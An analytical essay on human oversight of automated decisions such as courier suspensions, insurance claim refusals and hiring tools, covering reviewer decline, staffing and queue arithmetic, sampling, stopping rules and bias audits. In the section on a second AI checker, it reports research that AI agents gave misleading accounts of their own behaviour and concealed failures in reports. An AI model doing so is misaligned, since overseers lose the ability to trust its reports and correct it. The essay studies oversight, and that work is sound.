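Review can also lose its value when the software improves. Suppose the platform's engineers repair its location data, and the number of wrong flags falls from 200 to 20 a day, out of 2,000 flags in total. The reviewers now rarely see a case against an innocent courier, so they catch only 30% of the wrong flags instead of 60%, but they still mistakenly lift 5% of the correct ones. The 30% is an assumption.

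| Each day | Old system with review | Better system with weaker review | Better system without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent couriers flagged | 200 | 20 | 20 |
| Innocent couriers cleared by reviewers | 120 | 6 | 0 |
| Innocent couriers still suspended | 80 | 14 | 20 |
| Dishonest couriers reinstated by reviewers | 90 | 99 | 0 |

Innocent couriers are much better off, with 14 a day remaining suspended instead of 80, but this is almost entirely because of the engineers' work. The reviewers now clear six innocent couriers a day and reinstate 99 dishonest ones. That is 16.5 dishonest couriers reinstated for each innocent one cleared, compared with 0.75 under the old system. If all errors count equally, review used to reduce the daily total from 200 to 170 but now raises it from 20 to 113. Review now reduces harm only if suspending an honest courier is more than 16.5 times as bad as reinstating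 a dishonest one.

Most of this change would have happened even if the reviewers' detection rate had stayed at 60%. They would have cleared 12 innocent couriers and reinstated 99 dishonest ones, or 8.25 dishonest couriers for each innocent one. The better software alone raises the ratio 11-fold to this level, and the fall in detection then doubles it.

The reviewers could avoid most of the 99 mistakes by demanding stronger evidence before lifting a suspension. In the usual signal detection model, a reviewer who kept her original *d′* of 1.9 and fully adjusted to the new odds would reinstate only about four dishonest couriers a day, but also only about three of the 20 innocent ones, a detection rate of 16%. A falling detection rate therefore doesn't prove that reviewers have become lazy or lost their skill. To find out, the platform would also need to check how often they wrongly lift suspensions.

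A manager who looked only at results would see fewer wrongful suspensions and probably fewer complaints. The override rate would fall from 10.5% to about 5%, as one would expect after the software improved. The manager could not tell from these figures that the reviewers had become worse at finding errors.

The weakness would matter when the system failed. If a faulty update to the couriers' app brought back 200 wrong flags a day, reviewers who caught only 30% of them would clear 60 innocent couriers a day and miss 140, compared with the 80 they used to miss. The reviewers might become alert again after a few days, but by then some couriers would already have lost their accounts.

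### Can employers stop the decline?

To keep human review from weakening, Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them, giving them better screens, enforcing breaks and having them practice regularly without AI. They drew these measures from other research and did not test them.

Better screens have the most experimental support, but the results depend on what the screen shows. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Later research by Chen and colleagues found that showing people comparable examples improved their decisions. Kim and colleagues found that explanations from language models also increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, but that people were better at telling the two apart when they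 could check a source or notice an inconsistency. This suggests that a link to the restaurant's pickup record would help a reviewer on the delivery platform more than a paragraph about why the courier looks suspicious. These studies tested how well people judge an answer, but they didn't test whether people still check sources after a year in the job.

Having reviewers record their own view before they see the recommendation could also counter anchoring. But Mitchell and colleagues point out that people may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance, and an employer under pressure to cut costs may be tempted to remove a step its staff complain about.

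Some evidence also supports training that includes real failures of the system, but a single session may not be enough if the reviewer then sees the system succeed for months. Seeding the queue with deliberate errors could keep reminding her that the system can fail. But if only 20 of 2,000 daily flags were wrong, the platform would have to add 200 false ones a day to restore the old error rate of 10%. Reviewers would spend about a tenth more time, and ten of every eleven errors in their queue would be artificial.

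The endoscopy study gives some reason to doubt that rotating between assisted and unassisted work would prevent skill loss. The doctors still performed some colonoscopies without AI, and the researchers used those to measure the decline. If AI did cause the decline, occasional unaided practice wasn't enough to prevent it. The decline might have been worse without that practice, and a planned rotation with feedback might work better, but the study didn't test either possibility.

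The burden of disagreeing should be easier to remove, because the organisation usually creates it. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues in *How Context Matters* that earlier research focused on the limits of people's thinking and neglected their circumstances. Her study of the Polish system found that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all shaped how well frontline staff could oversee it. A ministry can't stop its counsellors from getting tired, but it can make sure that changing a category takes no more paperwork than approving it.

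People may also learn when to trust AI without much help, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for people to judge, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise. The distinction is fair for agents, but a flag on a courier's account is more like a search result. The child welfare caseworkers who ignored middling scores also suggest that people can learn to use a limited tool selectively.

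An employer could check whether its reviewers are getting worse at catching errors by testing them with the same mix of seeded errors every few months. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether reviews get shorter while approval rates stay the same. They warn, however, that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the data to rate staff. Small tests would miss a gradual decline. With 100 seeded errors in each test, a fall in the detection rate from 60% to 50% could easily be due to chance, and even a fall to 45% would be only just distinguishable from chance. With 400 in each test, the fall to 50% would be clear.

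## When does speed make it impractical to check each decision?

Even a reviewer who never tired or lost her skill could examine only so many cases a day. Checking every decision becomes impractical when more cases arrive than staff have time to read, when a decision must take effect before anyone could read the file, or when an output is so complex that verifying it takes about as long as doing the work from scratch.

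Volume, deadlines and complexity need different remedies, though people tend to call them all "speed". An organisation can deal with volume by hiring more reviewers or making fewer decisions. Extra reviewers don't help with a deadline, because a thousand people can't read a file in two seconds any better than one can. The organisation has to postpone the decision or leave it to software. Complexity requires simpler outputs or evidence that is easier to check.

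### How many reviewers it takes

The number of reviewers depends on three quantities:

reviewers needed = decisions per day × minutes per review ÷ productive minutes per reviewer

Suppose the delivery platform wants reviewers to spend 15 minutes on each of its 2,000 daily flags, enough to read the location record and phone the restaurant. If each reviewer has 360 productive minutes a day after breaks, meetings and training, the platform needs 2,000 × 15 ÷ 360 = 83.3, or 84 reviewers. Even ten-minute reviews would take 56 people, rather than the 42 calculated earlier for eight-hour days without a pause. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), which models staffing for governance reviews, similarly assumes 120 useful hours per person a month, or six hours a day over 20 days.

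If the platform employs only 20 reviewers, each has 3.6 minutes per flag. If flags then rise to 20,000 a day, that falls to about 22 seconds. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) cites a report that social media moderators handle 600 to 800 items a day. That gives them 36 to 48 seconds per item in an eight-hour shift, so a courier's account would get roughly half as much time as a social media post.

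The formula leaves out how much a reviewer can find in the time she has. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on food benefits in the United States, varied the time for checking each AI flag between 2.5 and 10 minutes. Human review without AI flags cost a median of 8.0 times as much as human review with them when checks were short, and 4.2 times as much when checks were long. But the simulation assumed that reviewers would correct the same errors however long they took. In practice, a reviewer with 2.5 minutes will probably miss errors that she would have found in 10.

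Patent offices provide some evidence of this. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on controlling AI output where mistakes have serious consequences, cites research showing that some promotions leave patent examiners with fewer hours per application. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. Presumably they grant more because refusing a patent means finding an earlier invention, which takes time. A rushed reviewer on the delivery platform would probably make the opposite mistake and leave too many workers suspended, since she needs evidence to lift a suspension but can approve one with a click.

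*Flow-by-Flow* also explains why managers may not notice. If *V* is the number of outputs, *p* the share that are wrong and *d* the detection rate, reviewers catch *Vpd* errors and miss *Vp*(1 − *d*). On the delivery platform, they caught 120 errors a day and missed 80. Suppose the flags increase tenfold and the same 84 reviewers, with a minute and a half per flag, catch only an assumed 10% of the errors. They would catch 200 errors a day and miss 1,800. A manager who counted corrections would think the reviewers were doing better than before.

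The platform can also partly control how many flags the system raises. Under the stricter evidence rule described earlier, the system raised 1,200 flags a day instead of 2,000. Reviewing each for 15 minutes would take 50 people rather than 84. An employer has less control over how many people apply for a job.

### When each case takes longer

AI systems' work has become harder to check as they produce more of it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* contrasts older systems, which gave a reviewer one prediction or score to check, with language models, which produce long texts, often for tasks with no single correct answer. Agents also take a series of actions, and a reviewer may have no practical way to find out why an agent took a particular one.

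Suppose the delivery platform replaces its simple flag with an AI-written report that makes 12 factual claims about the courier. If each claim takes five minutes to check, a full review takes an hour, though the software might write the report in seconds. The platform would need 334 reviewers for its 2,000 cases. The courier would have a more detailed accusation to answer, but the reviewers would be less able to tell whether it was true.

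More detailed review doesn't always solve the problem. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) describes a hypothetical lender whose AI agent proposes freezing accounts or sending them to debt collectors. A person reviews about 300 proposals a day, which leaves 72 seconds for each. In the paper's simulated records, the agent inferred customers' sex from their names, and its rate of adverse proposals was 6 percentage points higher for those it classified as women, at the same level of risk. As with the biased hiring advice, a reviewer who judged one case at a time would probably miss this, even with an hour for each.

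Automation can also create new work for reviewers. *The Last Human Gate* uses the example of an invented organisation that needs 140 full-time staff for its reviews. Under four sets of assumptions about how automation would work there, it would need from about 44 staff to 169. These figures are hypothetical, but they show why an organisation can't assume that a faster system needs fewer people to check it.

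### Why queues grow before capacity runs out

Eighty-four reviewers are the minimum, because cases don't arrive evenly and some take longer than others. The simplest queue model has one reviewer, with random arrivals and random review times. If she can complete μ cases a day and λ arrive, the average time from a case's arrival to its decision is 1 ÷ (μ − λ) days. A reviewer who takes 15 minutes per case can complete 24 in six hours.

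| Cases arriving per day | Share of capacity in use | Average time until a decision | Average number of open cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 83% | A quarter of a day | 5 |
| 23 | 96% | 1 day | 23 |
| 23.9 | 99.6% | 10 days | 239 |

From the first row to the last, her workload rises by less than a fifth, but the delay becomes 40 times as long. The delay depends on her spare capacity, which falls from four cases a day to a tenth of a case. Without spare capacity, she can't catch up after a busy morning. These are long-run averages, and a real desk might take years to reach the ten-day delay, but the backlog would grow in the meantime.

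A larger team can finish cases much sooner if it shares one queue. The platform's 84 reviewers can complete 2,016 cases a day, only 16 more than arrive. If the platform assigned cases at random to 84 separate queues, the average case would take more than five days. If whoever was free took the next case, the average would be just over half an hour under the same model, because one difficult case would no longer hold up everything behind it.

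But the shared queue would still have almost no protection against staff absences. If five reviewers were ill for ten working days, the other 79 could complete 1,896 cases a day, and a backlog of 1,040 cases would build up. All 84 reviewers would then need another 65 working days to clear it. With 90 reviewers, the same absences would cause no lasting backlog, since the remaining 85 could complete 2,040 cases a day.

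While suspensions wait for approval, dishonest couriers keep working and the platform loses money, so it has a reason to hire reviewers or hurry them. It has much less reason to clear a backlog of appeals, because innocent couriers are the ones who lose money while they wait.

### What one company did when volume doubled

Software development offers an unusually detailed record of how people review work when there is a lot of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before the developer merges it into the product.

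The company reached its goal. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, but the number of human reviewers grew by only half, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that people reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%.

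For every 100 pull requests the company used to handle, it now handled 310. People reviewed roughly 211 of them, up from 89, but the number nobody reviewed also rose, from about 11 to 99.

The usual measures of quality barely changed. Developers merged 85% of pull requests, down from 91%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues claim only that they found no sudden drop in quality, which doesn't show that the lost reviews were worthless. A high merge rate is weak evidence of quality once approval becomes easier to get. Reversals don't capture undetected defects or code that will be hard to maintain, and their share can fall because the total number of pull requests has grown. The study also didn't measure how many errors reviewers caught before or after the change.

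The results are even less informative about decisions that affect livelihoods, because steady reversal rates would be weaker evidence about suspensions than about code. A faulty program often fails where users can see it, and a developer can then undo the change. The closest equivalent for a suspension is a successful appeal, but successful appeals reveal only a small share of the errors.

Human review of code has declined more among some contributors than others. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use, the same share as in early 2024. The rate for AI pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive contributors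 caused most of it. Among contributors it calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% to below 30%, or to 40% when counting only continuously active projects.

### Refusing a claim in 1.2 seconds

Health insurance provides a more extreme case. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022. According to internal documents, they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. At Cigna, an algorithm called PXDX flagged tests and treatments that did not match the patient's diagnosis. Former employees said doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files.

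At 1.2 seconds each, the 300,000 refusals took about 100 hours of doctors' time. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 104 doctors reviewing claims full time for two months. Cigna had created much of this workload itself. Former executives said an ordinary refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it was cheaper to pay small claims than to review them.

In 2014, Cigna was paying for a nerve test without reviewing the claims. It estimated that adding the test to PXDX would lead to more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. If each refusal had still cost a few hundred dollars to process, Cigna would have lost money. The cost of review had protected patients from refusals of small claims until Cigna let doctors approve refusals in batches.

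Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and declined to answer further questions. It said the system existed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say that doctors could reject claims without examining them. Cigna also said the reviews did not deny anyone treatment, because they took place after patients had received care. That timing weakens the concern about medical harm, but it also means no urgent deadline prevented a proper review. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, defended it as an efficient way to refuse claims that Cigna had a right to refuse, and said that lower costs benefit everyone.

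The 1.2 seconds are strong evidence that doctors did not judge the cases, but we can't tell from them how many refusals were wrong. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. ProPublica later reported that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals of advance approval, and that about 80% of those appeals succeeded. The 80% figure can't be applied to PXDX, because the plans and decisions were different and people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Two Cigna members later sued in California, according to The Hospitalist, arguing that the company had not given claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require.

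One patient in ProPublica's report, a doctor, appealed Cigna's refusal to pay for a $350 blood test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, but an independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. Having to put that much effort into recovering $350 helps explain why so few people were expected to appeal.

### Does competition force people out?

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that companies will have little choice about removing people from decisions. As AI becomes better and faster at deciding, a company that insists on strict human oversight will fall behind rivals that don't, and may eventually go out of business. Because software is cheap to copy and human experts take years to train, companies that expect to automate a task also have less reason to train people to do it. Fewer people will then be able to check the results. Kulveit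 and colleagues doubt that people could supervise the AI, because its work would be too fast, large and complex.

This is part of a larger argument by Kulveit and colleagues, who think that economies and governments have served people fairly well largely because they needed people's work. If AI replaces that work, they fear that people will permanently lose influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such accounts for assuming that technological progress will continue without interruption. The objection matters for the long-term prediction but less for the courier, whose platform can already suspend accounts automatically.

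The opposing view is that organisations choose how fast they make decisions. An employer has to fill a shift that starts in an hour right away, but it can wait a day to dismiss someone and lose at most a day's wages. Neither Cigna nor the software company faced a deadline that ruled out human review. Cigna wanted to save money, and the software company was pursuing a target its own executive had set. Still, both cut back on human judgement when it became expensive, much as Kulveit and colleagues would predict. The pressure to do so seems to come more from the cost of reviewers than from a need to decide within seconds.

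The strength of that pressure depends on the decision. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour, the platform's 84 reviewers cost about $40,000 a day. If its 500,000 couriers each make ten deliveries a day, review adds less than one cent to the cost of a delivery, and a rival would be unlikely to win the market by saving that amount. The argument from competition is much more convincing when 10,000 people apply for one job. If each application takes ten minutes to read, the employer needs 278 reviewer-days, at a cost of about $133,000 for a single vacancy.

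A platform may also skip a worthwhile review without any pressure from rivals, because the benefits go to someone else. Suppose each of the 120 innocent couriers whom reviewers clear every day would otherwise lose ten days' work at $100 a day. The review saves them $120,000 and costs the platform $40,000. It is worth its cost overall if dishonest couriers commit less than $80,000 of fraud while they wait for a decision or after a mistaken reinstatement, which is about $44 for each of the 1,800 dishonest couriers flagged that day. But the platform pays for the reviewers and the fraud, while the couriers get the $120,000.

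A law can remove the competitive disadvantage by imposing the same cost on every company. If all platforms must have a person decide on suspensions, as the EU's Platform Work Directive requires, none can lawfully undercut the others by skipping that step. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that companies also use their wealth to influence the law, and employers' groups have asked the EU to weaken the platform rules. That is a reason to doubt that such laws will last, but it also implies that the speed of these decisions is partly a political choice.

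### Which decisions can wait?

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, proposes requiring human approval only when the time available for a decision is longer than a competent reviewer needs. Otherwise, the system should act within limits that people have set in advance, because queuing the case for approval would be a pretence. An organisation can apply this test by comparing its median review time with the time available and watching the length of the queue.

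The table applies the same idea to common decisions about livelihoods. The entries are rough judgements, and a particular employer or agency may differ.

| Decision | Volume | How long it can usually wait | Can the organisation undo it? | Can a person check each case first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offering a delivery or an urgent shift | Very high | Seconds to minutes | It can offer the next one, but the pay for this one is gone | No |
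| Cancelling a shift next week | High | Days | Yes, until the worker makes other plans | Usually |
| Rejecting a job application | Very high for popular jobs | Days to weeks | Only until someone else gets the job | Not for popular jobs |
| Refusing a loan | High | Hours to days | Yes, if the applicant can still use the money | Often, if staff check only refusals |
| Suspending a courier's account | Medium to high | Hours to a day, unless someone is in danger | It can reopen the account and repay lost income | Yes, with enough staff |
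| Stopping a benefit or demanding repayment | High when an agency checks everyone | Weeks | It can repay the money, but not always repair the damage | Yes, if the agency spreads out the cases |
| Dismissing an employee | Low | Days | Rarely in full | Yes |

Darapaneni and colleagues recommend a human check before actions that can't be undone, while letting reversible ones run automatically within a budget. They warn that whether an action is reversible depends on its effects in the world, not on whether a database entry can be changed back. A benefit agency can restore a payment with one click, but by then the household may have missed its rent and lost its home. A courier's reinstated account may look unchanged even though he has sold his bicycle.

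Most of the serious decisions in the table can wait at least a few hours. An organisation that says it must act at once may be combining an urgent step with one that can wait. If the delivery platform suspects that a courier is collecting money for fake deliveries, it might have to hold back a payment within seconds, before the money leaves its account. It can wait until the next day to decide whether the courier loses his job.

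Small, frequent decisions are harder to check individually. If software offers a courier 50 deliveries a day, nobody can examine each offer before it expires. Yet a courier who gets 10% fewer offers than he should loses about as much over a year as he would if the platform wrongly suspended him for five weeks.

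## How can people oversee a system when they can check only some of its decisions?

An organisation that can't check every decision has to choose which ones people will review and what the software may do without them. On the delivery platform, spending 15 minutes on each of the 2,000 daily flags would take 84 reviewers. If the platform employs only 20, they can review 480 flags a day, and the number of innocent couriers they help depends largely on which flags they are given.

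### Sending doubtful cases to people

In routing, software handles the cases that look clear and passes to people those where a mistake would do a lot of harm or the system's confidence score is low. Suppose 140 of the 200 wrong flags are among the 480 flags with the lowest confidence scores. As before, the reviewers lift 60% of the wrong flags they see and 5% of the right ones.

| Flags that people review | Reviewers needed | Innocent couriers cleared | Dishonest couriers cleared |
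|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 84 | 120 | 90 |
| 480 chosen at random | 20 | 29 | 22 |
| 480 with the lowest scores | 20 | 84 | 17 |

Routing gives the platform 70% of the benefit of a full review with less than a quarter of the staff. It may also help reviewers stay alert, because 29% of the files they open contain an error, up from 10%. The 60% detection rate may be an overestimate, though, since cases that are hard for software are often hard for people too.

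No reviewer sees the cases of the other 60 innocent couriers, because the system gave their flags high scores. It calculates the score from the same data as the flag, so bad data can distort both. If a phone mast fails, dozens of couriers in one district may lose their location signals halfway through a delivery. A system trained on past cases of couriers who cheated by switching off their phones could flag all of them and give every flag a high score.

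If flags with a score of 99% are right 99% of the time, the 1,520 flags that nobody reviews should include about 15 wrong ones, not 60. The platform can test whether the scores are that accurate only by having people investigate some high-scoring flags, which never happens when it routes flags by confidence.

The platform could choose which decisions a person reviews by how much the courier stands to lose, without relying on the confidence score. For example, it could send every suspension of a full-time courier to a human reviewer. But it would have to guess what each courier stands to lose, because its records rarely show this. Someone who delivers for ten hours a week may need that money to pay the rent.

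### Letting software grant but not refuse

Asymmetric automation allows software to make decisions in a person's favour but requires a human to make any decision against them. A lender's software could approve loans by itself while staff read every application it would have rejected, so that they spend their time on the decisions that could hurt an applicant.

A California law on health insurance, SB 1120 of 2024, comes close to asymmetric automation. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2024), software may not "deny, delay or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity, and a licensed professional must make an individual determination for each patient. Tobey, Birrane and Kopans (2024), in *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers*, read the law as banning AI from making any decision about medical necessity. If they are right, a professional must decide approvals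 too, which makes the law stricter than asymmetric automation.

Without the word "delay", an insurer could let software approve the easy requests and leave the rest in a queue for weeks, which for many patients would amount to a refusal.

Such a rule still depends on the person who makes the refusals, and Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Even a conscientious reviewer may start out biased, because she knows she sees only the files the software didn't approve.

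The organisation also controls how many files a reviewer gets. Suppose a benefit agency's software approves 90% of 10,000 claims, which leaves 1,000 for staff. Wrongful approvals cost the agency money, so it may make the software stricter. If approvals fall to 80%, the same staff have 2,000 claims to read and half as much time for each.

The method doesn't work when people compete for the same thing. If 10,000 people apply for a job and the software grants 50 interviews, it has in effect refused the other 9,950.

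### What a random sample can measure

Routing and asymmetric automation both leave many decisions unexamined. To estimate how many of those are wrong, staff can take a random sample of all the system's decisions and investigate each case thoroughly, preferably before they see the system's output.

Suppose the platform draws 20 flags a day for 20 days and spends 45 minutes on each. This takes the time of two and a half reviewers. If 40 of the 400 flags turn out to be wrong, the estimated error rate is 10%, with a 95% margin of

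1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.03,

or about 3 percentage points either way. The system therefore flags somewhere between 140 and 260 innocent couriers on an average day. The margin depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the number of decisions, so a platform with ten times as many flags could manage with the same 400 cases. Halving the margin would take 1,600.

A sample with no errors doesn't prove that the system makes none. If a share *p* of decisions is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in 300 random cases is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. If the platform found none, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of its flags were wrong. At 2,000 flags a day, it could still be flagging almost 20 innocent couriers a day. Samples are even less informative about errors that are rare in a large population. If the platform investigated 300 of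 its 500,000 accounts and found no cheats, there could still be nearly 5,000.

These calculations assume that the investigators get the right answer. Suppose they are no better than the ordinary reviewers, so they recognise 60% of wrong flags and object to 5% of right ones. When the true error rate is 10%, they would report 10.5%, which is close. But if the engineers cut the true rate to 1%, the investigators would still report about 5.6%, and most of those reported errors would be false alarms. The platform therefore needs to give sampled cases much more time than ordinary ones, and to test the investigators with seeded errors.

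Sampling can also uncover mistakes that normally go unnoticed. An employer could interview 100 randomly chosen applicants whom its software had rejected, without telling the interviewers which applicants those were. This would show roughly how often the software rejects people the employer would have liked to hire.

An overall error rate can hide serious harm to a small group. Suppose that 1% of the platform's flags concern couriers who deliver on foot, and that 30% of those flags are wrong because the software misclassifies slow trips as fake. Six innocent couriers would then be flagged each day. A sample of 400 flags would include only about four from this group, and there is a 24% chance that all four would be correct. Even if one of the four was wrong, the group's error rate could be from about 5% to 70%.

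The platform needs a separate sample for these couriers. Checking 200 of their flags would show the error rate for this group to within about 6 points. To estimate the overall error rate, the platform would then have to weight each group's results by the group's size. Pooling these 200 flags with 400 from everyone else without weighting would give 16.5% instead of 10%.

### When to stop the system

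Measuring the error rate protects people only if someone acts on the result. Under a stopping rule, the organisation commits in advance to halting the system if the errors in a sample exceed a set limit.

Suppose the platform samples 100 flags a week, of which ten are normally wrong, and decides to halt automatic suspensions if 18 or more are wrong. Chance alone would trigger a halt in about 1% of weeks, or roughly once every two years. If the true error rate doubled to 20%, the rule would have about a 73% chance of halting suspensions after the first week. Lowering the limit to 15 would raise that chance to 92%, but needless halts would occur about every 14 weeks.

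Even when the rule halts the system, it does so too late for some people. In a week when 20% of flags are wrong, the system flags 2,800 innocent couriers instead of the usual 1,400. The rule can also miss a sharp rise in errors in a small group. If the error rate for couriers on foot doubled from 30% to 60%, the overall rate would rise only from 10% to 10.3%, so the group needs its own limit as well as its own sample.

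Choosing the limit means deciding how many innocent couriers may lose their accounts before the platform has to act. If the platform chooses alone, it has a financial reason to set a loose limit. It would be better for a regulator or the couriers' representatives to agree on the limit before the system starts, when nobody knows yet how inconvenient it will be. The EU's Platform Work Directive already involves workers' representatives in evaluating these systems, but an evaluation every two years is far too infrequent for a stopping rule.

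The staff who run the sample should be able to halt the system without asking the manager whose targets depend on it, and that manager shouldn't be able to restart it. Whoever restarts it should require evidence that the engineers have found and fixed the cause, as well as a new sample below the limit, because one good sample could be luck.

The organisation also has to decide what happens during a halt. For couriers, the obvious answer is to keep accounts open until a person decides, unless someone is in danger. An employer would have to have people read the applications or leave the vacancy open. If it has already dismissed the recruiters who used to read them, it may be unable to follow its own rule on halts.

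### Can a second AI do the checking?

A second AI could examine every flag for much less than 84 reviewers would cost. If it caught 80% of the 200 wrong flags, 40 innocent couriers a day would remain suspended, half as many as after a full human review.

This assumes that every error is one the second AI could detect. Suppose instead that neither system can detect half of the 200 errors, for instance because both rely on the same faulty location log. The second AI then catches 80% of the other 100, so 120 innocent couriers remain suspended and the true detection rate is 40%.

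The platform could easily miss this problem if it tested the second AI on errors it already knew about. Most of those errors would probably be the visible kind, so the detection rate would look close to 80%. A fairer test would use errors that people found by thoroughly investigating a random sample of decisions.

Agreement between the two systems is also weak evidence that they are right. If the second AI also objects to 5% of the correct flags, the systems disagree about 250 flags a day when they share no blind spots, but only about 170 when neither can detect half the errors. A manager who saw fewer disagreements might conclude that the flags were becoming more accurate.

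Giving the second AI different evidence should help more than buying it from a different company. A model that reads the restaurant's pickup records might detect that a courier did collect a meal, whereas another model reading the same faulty location log would probably repeat the first one's mistake. The second AI should also work from the original records rather than the first one's summary. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which AI agents gave misleading accounts of their own behaviour and wrote reports that concealed failures. It also warns that systems with several AI components, including ones that evaluate the others' work, can obscure critical information before any person sees the result.

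It is safer to have the second AI choose cases for people to review. Examining the 250 disagreements for 15 minutes each would take 11 reviewers. At their usual detection rate, they would clear 96 innocent couriers a day, more than the 20 reviewers cleared under routing by confidence. But with the shared blind spots, they would clear only 48.

### Should the system be in use at all?

These methods all assume that the organisation will use the system. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that promising human oversight can stop people from asking whether the organisation should use the system at all. Policymakers require a person to oversee each decision without checking whether people can do this well. The requirement makes the algorithm look safe, so an agency can adopt a flawed or controversial system that it might otherwise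 have had to defend.

If Green is right, requiring human review can be worse than not requiring it, because without the requirement the agency would have to argue that the algorithm was good enough to work alone. The call workers in Allegheny County are a partial counterexample, since they corrected many of their tool's underestimates. But nobody knew they would do this before the county introduced the tool, and Green objects to agencies relying on oversight without such evidence.

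He therefore proposes two stages, in which an agency first justifies the algorithm and its oversight in writing and then seeks public approval. For Robodebt, the Australian government would have had to show that differences between tax data and reported incomes reliably indicated real debts. It would also have needed evidence that staff working under volume targets would stop incorrect notices. It probably could not have shown either.

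Green's criticism concerns people judging individual decisions, so it doesn't apply directly to sampling or stopping rules. These methods could still mislead the public in the same way if an agency advertised its weekly samples but set a limit so loose that the system would never stop. They also make up for a weakness in his proposal, because evidence from before a launch can't reveal everything that will go wrong later. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* makes this point about agents, which can combine their actions in too many ways for anyone to test in advance.

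The proposal is also harder to apply to private companies. An elected council can approve or reject a benefit agency's algorithm, but a delivery platform has no voters, so a law would have to specify who approves its system and by what standard.

### New York's bias audits

New York City has tried a version of the first stage. Under Local Law 144, employers may not use certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias and the employer has given the required notices, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department began enforcing the law in July 2023. Employers must repeat the audit every year and publish a summary.

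The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although the employer may be breaking other discrimination laws. The ratio also doesn't measure accuracy, so a tool that picked applicants at random would get a ratio close to 1 while rejecting most of the best candidates.

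Few employers published anything at first. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found that 18 had published audit reports and 13 had published notices. These figures don't show that the others broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers them. The law applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. For example, the law covers a tool if its score counts for 40% of the decision and an interview and a work sample count for 30% each. If the employer changes the weights to 35% for the score, 35% for the interview and 30% for the work sample, the same tool no longer needs an audit.

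This closely fits Green's argument. An employer can avoid having to produce evidence about its software by claiming that people's judgement counts for at least as much as the software's output, and an applicant cannot check whether this is true.

The published audits also have serious gaps. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 they could find up to November 2024. In 83% of them, the employer didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. To see how much this matters, suppose 50 more people applied in the example above and nobody recorded their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, it would have selected 40 of 150 women, and their impact ratio would be 0.53. If the tool had selected all 50 women instead, the ratio would be 1.2.

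With similar calculations, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 if all the missing applicants belonged to the group in question, which they consider unlikely. The figure was 28% when they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the known ones. Under both assumptions, the missing data make a reported ratio above 0.8 weaker evidence of fairness.

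Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This often excluded Native Americans and Pacific Islanders, who would need separate samples. Some employers relied on data pooled from several companies, so applicants often couldn't tell how the tool performed at the company where they were applying. One audit used randomly generated scores, which can't show how the real tool treats people.

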